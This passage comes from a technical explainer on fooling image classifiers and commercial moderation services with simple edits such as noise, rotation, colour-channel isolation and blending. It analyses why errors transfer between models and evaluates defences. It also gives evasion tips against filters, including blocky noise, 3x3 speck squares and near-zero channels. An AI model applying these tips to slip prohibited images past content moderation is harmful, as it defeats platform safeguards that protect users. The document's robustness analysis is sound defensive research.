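A κ of 0 means that two networks agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always succeed and fail on the same pictures. Suppose each network labels 80 of 100 edited pictures correctly. By chance they would agree on 68, because 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 is 0.68. If they agree on 90, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. They share 15 errors, and each makes five that the other doesn't. A picture that fools one network therefore has a 75% chance of fooling the other, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

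Real networks reached scores like this. These are the results for some pairs on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |

CORnet-S is a network modelled on the primate visual system, but its errors resembled those of ResNet-50 far more than those of people. The highest agreement score was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, although these two networks differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. They classified only 24% and 20% of the drawings correctly, so this score means they were both right or both wrong on about 93% of the drawings, compared with 66% expected by chance.

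The networks had difficulties in common that people did not have, and a simple edit needs these to work on a model the attacker has never seen. Some pictures are harder than others, which alone would produce a score above zero, but those pictures should be harder for people too, and the networks' errors hardly overlapped with people's.

The training pictures are a likely cause of the overlap, since it hardly depended on the design of the network. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, where photographs are mostly upright, in colour and free of heavy noise. The evidence is incomplete, because Geirhos and colleagues did not compare networks trained on different collections, and their comparison did not use rotated, noisy or blended pictures. Providers of commercial services don't usually publish their training pictures, so we can only infer that their models share weaknesses for the same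 reason.

Error consistency is also less useful when an edit fools nearly everything. If two services each mislabel 98 of 100 edited cats, they must both mislabel at least 96 of the same cats, whatever the reason. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses the related problem that κ depends on the accuracies of the two classifiers being compared. So scores from experiments with very different accuracies are only roughly comparable.

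### Why noise doesn't need to be aimed

Geometry explains how random noise can fool a network without being fitted to it, and why the noise has to be so strong. A picture with *n* colour values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Suppose the boundary between the right label and a wrong one is flat and lies at distance *d* from the picture. Let *w* be the direction of the shortest path to the boundary, written as a list of *n* numbers whose squares add to 1.

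Gaussian noise adds a random value $z_i$ with standard deviation *s* to each colour value. Only the part of the noise that points along *w* brings the picture closer to the boundary. That part is the sum of all the products $w_i z_i$. A sum of independent normal values is also normal, and its variance is

$$\sum_i w_i^2 s^2 = s^2$$

The noise therefore moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation *s*, however many colour values the picture has. The label changes if this amount exceeds *d*, which happens with probability

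$$\text{error rate} = \Phi(-d/s)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal value is below *t*. In the example from Ford and colleagues, where *s* is 0.1 and 1% of noisy copies get a wrong label, −*d*/*s* is −2.33, which gives their distance of 0.23.

The noise as a whole is much longer than that. Its length is the square root of the sum of *n* squared values, which is close to *s*√*n*. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is 150,528 and √*n* is 388, so the typical length is 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the boundary. Nearly all the noise runs parallel to the boundary and does not help change the label, but the viewer still sees it. At this strength the PSNR is 20 dB.

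An optimised attack puts its whole change in the direction *w*, so a length of 0.23 is enough. This typically changes each colour value by about 0.15 of one brightness step out of 255, which is too little to see. But *w* is specific to one picture and one model. If the corresponding direction in another model is at an angle θ to *w*, and that model's boundary is also at distance *d*, the change must have length *d*/cos θ. This is twice as long at 60 degrees, and at 90 degrees a change of any length fails to reach the boundary.

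Noise doesn't have this problem, because its standard deviation is *s* in every direction. The same noise therefore moves the picture towards an unfamiliar model's boundary equally well on average, whichever direction the boundary lies in. But because the attacker doesn't know that direction, the noise has to be strong enough to damage the picture visibly. The attacker can also try again with new noise. If each noisy copy has a 1% chance of getting a wrong label, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies will get one.

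Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had earlier derived a similar result by moving a picture along one random direction until its label changed. With a flat boundary, the required distance is about √*n* times the shortest one. If the attacker instead looks for the best combination of *m* random patterns, the factor falls to about √(*n*/*m*). When *m* is 1% of *n*, the change need only be ten times as long as the shortest one, and may still be hard to see.

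Their second result helps explain why attacks that start from random patterns, such as Guo and colleagues' attack on Google's service, can succeed without gradients. Each useful answer from the service helps the attacker find a better direction, which reduces the need for visible noise. An attacker who sends a picture only once gets no such feedback and has to use stronger noise.

### Boundaries that are not flat

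Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is useful only if the boundary curves gently near the picture. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. For their result to hold when *m* is 1% of *n*, this radius has to be at least about 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. They couldn't calculate the radius for real networks, but in two-dimensional slices through the space, the boundaries were nearly flat except where the regions of several labels met.

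They also tested the prediction directly on four networks, with 1,000 pictures each. The average distance needed was within 10% of the formula's value for every *m* they tried, down to 1% of *n*. They didn't test the case of a single random direction, where the condition on bending is much stricter.

Ford and colleagues' measurements also fit the formula for most pictures, but not all. For a photograph of a panda, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But the search also found an error with another label, "indri", at only 0.024. One flat boundary can't represent a picture with many wrong labels around it. Ford and colleagues also found an exception in a digit classifier whose training against small crafted changes made it more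 resistant to those changes but not to noise.

One of their results holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at *s* = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. No boundary with the same error rate keeps the typical noisy copy farther from an error than a flat one does. These distances are measured from the noisy copies, though, not from the original picture.

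The flat model fails most clearly under heavy noise. If *d* stays at 0.23, it predicts these error rates:

| Standard deviation *s* | PSNR before clipping | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20.0 dB | 1% |
| 0.20 | 14.0 dB | 12% |
| 0.30 | 10.5 dB | 22% |
| 0.45 | 6.9 dB | 30% |

The predicted rate can't exceed 50%, because half of all noise draws move the picture away from the boundary. Yet heavy noise fooled Google's service on every picture in 2017 and apparently on nearly every cat picture in 2019. Several boundaries on different sides of a picture can push the rate above 50%. Noise may also change the network's responses in the same way each time, as when ResNet-152 labelled almost every heavily noisy picture "bottle". The geometry therefore predicts the first few errors well but doesn't explain escape rates near 100%.

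Salt-and-pepper noise fits the formula only in part. The distance it moves a mid-grey picture towards a flat boundary is also approximately normally distributed, as long as a few pixels don't dominate *w*. The noise has a standard deviation of √*p*/2 at density *p*, or 0.19 at 14.25%, the average density needed against Google's service. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives bounds for other kinds of random noise and reports that they accurately predict how real networks behave. But with a flat boundary, any two kinds of noise with the same standard deviation should do the same damage, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that a network trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

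The formula does not apply to rotation, because rotation isn't a random change with equal strength in every direction. The picture itself determines how each value changes, and it follows a curved path through the space as the angle grows. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network that misclassifies a picture at one angle can classify it correctly at a larger one. On a straight path across one flat boundary, the picture would stay misclassified. Channel isolation and greyscale conversion don't involve random directions either. For these edits, the main explanation is what the network saw in training.

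### Shared errors in the models of 2025 and 2026

Current models still share errors, though perhaps fewer than networks did in 2020. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) had three recent commercial models click on items in pictures and compared their errors. The table shows how often a second answer repeated the first one's wrong position, for answers from the same model and from different models.

| Model that made the error | Same error from the same model | Same error from another model |
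|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |

Two models with unrelated errors would rarely click on the same wrong spot, so an overlap of 29% to 48% is high, though it is far lower than the overlap between repeated runs of the same model. These results suggest that errors on one company's model are a useful but unreliable guide to errors on another's, and that sending the same picture to the same model again will mostly produce the same error. However, the figures for GPT-6.1 are based on only 23 errors, and the task was to locate items in unedited pictures.

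In a more extreme example from medical imaging, *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that every model tested misclassified the same 823 skin images, whereas chance would produce between 0 and about 3. The chance calculation treats every image as equally difficult, so a group of ambiguous images could explain the result without any weakness peculiar to the models. The study lists ambiguity as a possible cause, along with shared training data and similar model designs. Ambiguous images are of little use for a simple-edit attack, because people can't tell what they show either.

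Comparisons with people help separate these causes. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models trained on huge collections of web pictures and found error consistencies with people of 0.15 to 0.45. ResNet-50 scored 0.07 in 2020, though on different pictures. If the improvement is real, more of the models' failures now occur on pictures that people also find difficult, so fewer of those failures are useful to an attacker.

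Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distorted pictures by how hard people found them and compared the errors of three types of model with people's. Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people, but no model came near the level of agreement between two people. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers, a newer design, were closer to people depended on the strength of the distortion, though the paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about which was closer under mild distortion. This suggests that design matters more among current models than it did among the 16 networks of 2020, so an edit that works on one type may work less well on another.

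Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, asked whether the same pictures fail under different kinds of damage. For each of 44 classifiers, they used digital damage such as noise to find the 20% of correctly labelled pictures that seemed most at risk. They then compared this group with the pictures the classifier got wrong when shown photographs of them on a screen or in print. Under mild conditions, the group contained 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Some pictures are evidently fragile under many kinds of change. An attacker with a large collection could test the pictures on an open model and upload the fragile ones. But Wei and colleagues compared each classifier only with itself, so their main result doesn't show how well this selection would work against another model.

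### When an edit doesn't carry over

A weakness that is common in one group of models can be milder or missing in another. Amazon's service had a much lower escape rate than the other three services under noise, rotation and colour edits. Greyscale conversion had no effect on two of the pornography detectors that Li and colleagues tested. Among newer models, minimal noise almost destroyed ALIGN's ability to classify faces by emotion but hardly affected CLIP's.

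Goodman and Wei suspected that Amazon cleaned up pictures before classifying them, and Yin and colleagues' results show why this is hard to check from outside. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that received pictures without fine detail and another trained on noisy pictures. On Gaussian noise, the ordinary network was 44.9% accurate, the one that received pictures without fine detail was 49.0% accurate, and the one trained on noisy pictures was 69.6% accurate. Both of the modified networks did worse than the ordinary one on fog and low contrast. A customer who saw this pattern in a service's answers couldn't tell whether it came from a filter in front of the model or from the model's training.

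The difference matters to an attacker because a filter that removes specks doesn't protect against a quarter turn, while training on varied pictures may protect against both. It is equally unclear why greyscale conversion has no effect. The detector may have learned from black-and-white pictures, it may discard colour before classifying, or colour may never have mattered for that class. Without access to the system, an attacker can only find out which edits still work by trying them.

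## Defences and what they cost

A company that uses someone else's vision service can't retrain the model, but it can repair pictures before sending them. The provider can also repair pictures, and it can change the model or its training. A pipeline against simple edits would check for empty colour channels, filter out noise, rotate the picture upright and pass it to a classifier trained on altered pictures. Noise filtering should come before rotation, because interpolation during rotation spreads isolated specks into neighbouring pixels. Each step can also damage unedited pictures.

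### Checking for empty channels

An isolated colour channel is easy to detect, since an ordinary photograph almost never has two channels at zero throughout. Goodman and Wei suggest either rejecting such a picture as an attempt to cheat or turning the surviving channel into a greyscale picture. The second option works well only if the program copies the channel. Ordinary greyscale conversion is a poor repair, because it multiplies each channel by its usual weight even when the other two are empty. For a blue-only picture this gives

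$$Y = 0.299 \cdot 0 + 0.587 \cdot 0 + 0.114\,B = 0.114\,B$$

which keeps 11.4% of the blue channel's brightness.

| Blue-only picture | After ordinary greyscale conversion | After copying blue into all three channels |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, blue value 255 | 29 | 255 |
| Grey wall, blue value 200 | 23 | 200 |
| Edge with a step of 80 | step of 9 | step of 80 |

Converting a blue-only picture to greyscale also reduces its 256 levels of blue to 30 levels of grey. Brightening the result restores the range but not the levels that rounding merged. The loss is smaller for a red-only picture, which keeps 29.9% of its brightness, and for a green-only one, which keeps 58.7%.

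Copying the strongest channel into the other two doesn't restore the colours, so the classifier still receives a black-and-white picture. An attacker can defeat a check for exact zeros by setting the removed channels to 3 instead, and JPEG compression may also change the zeros by accident. A safer check would look for channels that hardly vary, but it would also flag photographs taken under a red stage light. Copying the strongest channel would do little harm to these photographs, but rejecting them would turn away honest users.

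### The median filter

A median filter replaces each value with the middle one of the values around it. In this 3 by 3 window from one colour channel, salt-and-pepper noise has turned the centre and one neighbour white:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 118 & 122 & 120 \\ 125 & 255 & 119 \\ 255 & 121 & 123 \end{pmatrix}$$

In order, the values are 118, 119, 120, 121, 122, 123, 125, 255 and 255. The fifth is 122, so the centre becomes 122, which matches its surroundings. An average would give 151, because the two white values raise it.

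A 3×3 median filter fails when at least five of the nine values in its window are black or at least five are white. In an even grey area, it fails for fewer than one value in 2,500 at a noise density of 14.25%, the average that the 2017 attack on Google needed. At 35%, it fails for about 2% of values, as many as in Goodman and Wei's second-lightest setting. A larger window would remove these remaining errors as well.

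Median filtering also removes fine detail. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 window, so the filter erases it as if it were noise. Goodman and Wei got the best protection from a window 11 pixels wide, which erases any straight line up to five pixels wide. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that could remove whiskers and most print. They also found that larger windows made the filtered pictures less similar to the originals, so the window that helped their classifier most did not restore the picture best. It may have helped most because the classifier's training had included filtered pictures.

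### The Gaussian filter

Gaussian noise changes nearly every value by a moderate amount, so there are few outliers for a median filter to discard. A Gaussian filter takes a weighted average instead, with the largest weight at the centre. A common 3 by 3 version uses the weights

$$\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Gaussian filter multiplies the noise's standard deviation by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which is 6/16, so noise of 57 steps falls to about 21. A median filter of the same size would leave about 23 in an even area, which is only slightly worse. Using a Gaussian filter on salt-and-pepper noise is a worse mistake, because averaging spreads the specks over their neighbours. In Goodman and Wei's tests, too, the Gaussian filter protected better against Gaussian noise and the median filter against salt-and-pepper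 noise.

Averaging also softens real edges. Where brightness jumps from 100 to 200, the pixels on either side of the boundary become 125 and 175. Goodman and Wei's best Gaussian window was 29 pixels wide. If they used the default blur setting in OpenCV, their software library, stripes that repeat every ten pixels would lose about 99% of their contrast. This would remove much of the detail used by a network that identifies animals by their fur.

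### Filtering pictures for Google's service

Hosseini and colleagues tested filters on Google's commercial service in 2017. They used a weighted-average filter designed for salt-and-pepper noise and, for Gaussian noise, a filter that keeps only low frequencies. On all their sample photographs and portraits, the service returned mostly the same labels for the filtered images as for the originals.

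Adding 10% noise to the antelope photograph had replaced every label with an unrelated one. After filtering, the image had a PSNR of 33 dB, and the service returned all eight original labels with confidences within one point of their original values. Filtering also let the service detect the faces in two noisy portraits and read the text it had missed in another picture.

Hosseini and colleagues describe the labels as "mostly the same" but don't say how many changed. They wanted a filter that preserved accuracy on clean pictures, but they report no results for filtered clean pictures. A provider would need those results most, since nearly all the pictures it receives are presumably clean. It could limit any loss of accuracy by filtering only pictures that look noisy, but the defence would then depend on recognising the noise.

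### Turning the picture upright

To correct rotation, Apte and colleagues built a network that predicts a picture's rotation angle. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 on 41,372 randomly rotated street pictures. The network has 360 outputs, one for each whole degree. Their pipeline turns the picture back by the predicted angle, trims the black border and sends the result to Google's service.

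The network sometimes left a picture upside down, so the pipeline feeds the corrected picture through it a second time. The picture ends upright if the second prediction is right and upside down if that prediction is wrong by half a turn, whichever way up the first pass left it. The second pass therefore helps only if the network makes fewer such mistakes on level pictures than on tilted ones. That is plausible, but Apte and colleagues don't report how often either pass failed.

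They tested the pipeline on 100 street pictures, rotated in steps of three degrees. The service's labels for corrected pictures were much closer to the original labels than those for rotated pictures, but this result appears only as a graph without numbers. The black border may have made the task easier, because the edges of a tilted rectangle show its angle but not whether it is upside down, and the network made the same half-turn mistake. An attacker could remove this clue by cropping out the border. Street pictures are also full of vertical walls and level roads, so the network might do worse on a close-up of a face or a plate of food.

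The correction adds two network runs to every query. If the classifier is about the same size as the angle predictor, this triples the computation. The correction can also rotate a picture that was already upright, and Apte and colleagues don't give a separate error rate for such pictures.

General vision-language models would not reliably replace the angle predictor, since they confuse clockwise and counter-clockwise quarter turns. Niu and colleagues gave them captions, depth maps and object outlines, which helped little. Supplying every aid at once lowered one small model's accuracy on counter-clockwise quarter turns from 51% to 26%. A voting method worked better. They turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model for the angle of each copy, subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the majority. This improved the weaker models, but it takes several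 queries per picture and assumes that the attacker uses only quarter turns.

### Choosing the most typical version

A corrector can also try several versions of a picture and keep the one that looks most like an ordinary photograph. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, do this without training a new network. For a picture *x*, a set of possible changes *T* and a classifier *f*, their method computes

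$$t^* = \underset{t \in T}{\arg\min}\; E(t(x)), \qquad y = f(t^*(x))$$

The energy *E* is low for typical pictures and high for unusual ones. One part comes from CLIP and falls when the picture clearly matches some category. The other comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise, and measures the generator's error in predicting noise added to the picture. Upright pictures should have lower energy because both models were trained mostly on upright photographs, so the same bias that makes rotation an effective attack also helps to undo it.

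Singhal and colleagues report that the method matched or beat a corrector trained specifically for rotation. Trying eight evenly spaced rotations takes eight evaluations, and the best one can still be 22.5 degrees off. For continuous changes, such as colour shifts, the search typically needs 50 to 100 evaluations. This is probably too much computation for a website that checks millions of uploads.

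The method guarantees the same answer for every version of an image only if the change is reversible. Noise and channel isolation destroy information, so no rotation or colour shift can undo them. Singhal and colleagues also note that a consistent answer can still be wrong.

### A defended network with four classes

Goodman and Wei couldn't retrain a cloud model, so they tested their defences only on their own VGG19 network. The network distinguished four classes (tench, goldfish, white shark and cat), with 1,300 training pictures and 50 test pictures for each. During training, they rotated the pictures by any angle, cropped them at random, converted half to greyscale and flipped half.

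| Edit | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Share of the range above chance, without | Share of the range above chance, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 0.80 | 47% | 73% |
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.80 | 60% | 73% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.50 | 0.95 | 33% | 93% |
| Colour edits | 0.40 | 0.80 | 20% | 73% |
| Blending | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0% | 20% |

With four equally common classes, guessing is right 25% of the time. The last two columns rescale the accuracies so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect network scores 100%. On blended images, the undefended network did no better than guessing, and the defence achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement.

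The result for salt-and-pepper noise is convincing. The results for the other edits are more modest. The network with augmented training still mislabelled about one in five of those edited pictures, compared with three in 200 unedited ones. Of the four simple edits, rotation showed the least improvement, even though training had covered every angle. Goodman and Wei's plots show no effect of the noise filter on rotation, as expected.

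Augmentation lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 99.5% to 98.5%, or two pictures in 200. Goodman and Wei call this acceptable, but they don't report accuracy on clean pictures with the filters on. They also don't make clear which filter produced the Gaussian-noise result. Their settings list the Gaussian filter under training, and only a median filter and greyscale conversion for incoming pictures.

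Three fish and a cat are easy to tell apart. These defences remove fine detail and colour, so they would probably reduce accuracy more for a service that has to separate breeds of cat or species of bird.

The training set included greyscale pictures but no blends, so the experiment doesn't rule out a defence that trains on blended pictures and keeps the label of the content that matters, such as "violent".

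### Whether training on one edit protects against others

Data augmentation works very well on the edits it includes. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several kinds of edit, using the 16 everyday categories from their tests with people. Each network beat people by a large margin on the kind of edit it was trained on. A single network trained on eight kinds at once also reached high accuracy on all of them.

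Geirhos and colleagues found that training a network on one kind of image damage gave it little protection against others. Accuracy rose slightly on a few kinds and fell on some. Training on uniform noise did not even prepare a network for salt-and-pepper noise, or vice versa. They then trained networks on every kind of damage except one of these two noises. Accuracy on the noise left out of training was 11 to 14%, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

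Yin and colleagues got more encouraging results on CIFAR-10, where training on Gaussian noise also helped greatly against salt-and-pepper noise. The two experiments differ in image size, noise strength and training. Some protection evidently carries over between kinds of noise, but a defender can't count on it at the noise strengths an attacker might choose.

Newer augmentation methods vary the training pictures more broadly instead of copying one known edit. *Suppress and Diversify*, a paper from August 2026, describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to image damage. It also finds that features that withstand Gaussian noise become scarcer in a network's deeper layers, so later layers can lose information that earlier ones preserved.

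Whether augmentation improves robustness depends on the kind of variation it adds. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared many augmentation methods on damaged pictures, optimised attacks and changes of visual style. Every method that produced at least some pictures close to the originals improved overall robustness. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, was among the best. StyleAug, which repaints pictures in random styles, produced none close to the originals and did not improve robustness.

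Tests of these methods can make protection against new edits look broader than it is. *BIRD* (2025), for example, trained its source networks on 15 kinds of damage, then tested the networks that learned from them on four other kinds. One of these, speckle noise, resembles the three kinds of noise in the training set. The 19 kinds did not include rotation, channel isolation or blending with a photograph. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses a stricter test, which adds a second collection of damage chosen to be more varied and less like the first.

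Augmentation can also raise average accuracy while lowering it for some classes. Singhal and colleagues cite work showing that augmentation works poorly for rare classes and makes the network worse on others. A provider that checks only average accuracy could miss a large drop in accuracy on one kind of prohibited picture.

### Larger models and different designs

Making a model larger is not a dependable defence. Larger ResNeXt networks handled damaged images better in 2019, but the results for ALIGN, OpenCLIP and Gemini show that newer models and larger training sets don't reliably make classifiers robust. The models in these comparisons differ in several ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of scale.

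A design change can solve one problem without solving a closely related one. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (April 2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues modified VGG-16, an older network whose last layers depend on where in the picture each feature appears. They averaged each filter's responses over the whole picture, so the last layer receives the strength of each feature but not its position.

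The tests covered four versions on 160 ImageNet classes, with shifts of up to 50 pixels. Copies of the same picture filled the gaps left by the shifts, to avoid black borders.

| Version | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean loss compared with the centred picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Averages taken at several depths | 0.636 | 0.05 |
| One average before the last layer | 0.664 | 0.06 |
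| Positions kept at several depths | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Averaging reduced the loss from shifts by a third or more without a clear drop in accuracy. Using a single average also cut the number of weights that needed training from 5.2 million to 82,080. Some sensitivity to shifts remained because of subsampling, the cause Azulay and Weiss had identified in 2018.

Under rotation, accuracy fell steadily in all four versions as the angle rose from 0 to 20 degrees. The original layout and the version that kept positions did best, staying above 0.62 at 20 degrees. The version that lost the least accuracy from shifts had the lowest accuracy under rotation. Averaging discards a feature's position but leaves the filters just as sensitive to its orientation.

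Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that design is a better way to make networks robust than augmentation. Their evidence for this is weak, because the four networks they compare differ in design but not in augmentation. Singhal and colleagues discuss another design, the equivariant network, which builds in rotation so that its responses turn with the image. They note that this approach doesn't extend to complicated changes such as a new viewpoint in three dimensions.

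### When the attacker knows the filter

Each repair depends on the edit having a certain property, and an attacker who knows the property can avoid it. A 3 by 3 median filter depends on specks being isolated. If the attacker draws white squares of 3 by 3 pixels instead, the filter removes only the four corner pixels of each square. A small Gaussian filter depends on noise varying from pixel to pixel. An attacker can generate noise on a grid of 28 by 28 cells and enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels, so that each cell becomes a uniform block whose interior the filter leaves unchanged.

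The defender can respond by using a wider filter, which erases more of the picture, or by training the classifier on the new noise. Filters are quick to replace but easy to work around. Hosseini and colleagues preferred them because retraining may be impractical.

Attackers can also combine edits, which makes defence harder. Goodman and Wei's 16 settings consist of eight kinds or strengths of noise, four angles and four colour edits. An attacker who uses at most one from each group, and at least one overall, has 9 · 5 · 5 − 1, or 224, versions to choose from. A defence that handles all 16 single edits may still fail on some combinations. For instance, a noisy, tilted picture can mislead the angle predictor, because the predictor is itself a neural network. But combining edits also makes the picture harder for people to recognise, which limits how heavily an attacker can edit it.

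Attackers can also adapt optimised attacks to a defence. *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which fixed resizing, cropping or rounding of pixel values weakened such attacks only until the attackers worked out the hidden step from the model's outputs and fitted their changes to it.

A provider could also compare each query with earlier ones and reject near copies. This might catch someone who resends a picture at ten angles, if the comparison can match rotated copies. Ali and colleagues cite an attack that evades such systems by selecting queries that they don't match to earlier ones.

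### Random rotation as a defence

Defenders also use rotation and cropping themselves, against optimised attacks. An attacker who searches by queries adds a small change *u*, scaled by a step size *μ*, to a picture *x* and checks whether the score *f* for the right label has moved in the desired direction. If the service applies a new random transformation to every query, the attacker sees

$$m(x) = f(t_1(x + \mu u)) - f(t_2(x))$$

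where $t_1$ and $t_2$ might be turns of 4 and −7 degrees. The score can now rise or fall because of the turn alone, so the attacker often keeps useless changes and discards useful ones.

Ali and colleagues tested random turns of up to 10 degrees either way, and random crops that they resized to the original dimensions. They compared these with an established defence that adds Gaussian noise to every query. All the networks had already learned to resist small crafted changes in training. The attacker could move each pixel value by up to 12.75 steps out of 255 and averaged ten answers at each step to reduce the randomness. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

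| Defence added | Accuracy, unedited pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 9.8% |
| Random noise | 56.7% | 18.1% |
| Random rotation | 59.1% | 25.6% |
| Random crop and resize | 59.9% | 27.5% |

Cropping nearly tripled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unedited pictures by 1.7 points. The attacker could make up to 100,000 queries per picture, which would cost $150 at Google's 2019 price.

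The protection comes from the randomness rather than the rotation itself. In a test on CIFAR-10 with another network, a fixed turn of 10 degrees lowered accuracy under attack from 36.1% to 26.6%. The service also has to classify several random versions of each picture and take a vote, which multiplies the computation by 10 or 50 in these tests. When random cropping was used on CIFAR-10 with only one version of each picture, the network did worse under attack than with no defence. Ali and colleagues warn that an attacker who averages more than 500 answers might defeat the defence, and they did not test image changes fitted to a substitute model.

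This defence offers little protection against simple edits. An attacker who rotates a picture by 90 degrees doesn't search by comparing scores, so the defence has no search to disrupt. If the defence then turns the picture by up to 10 degrees, the picture is still on its side.
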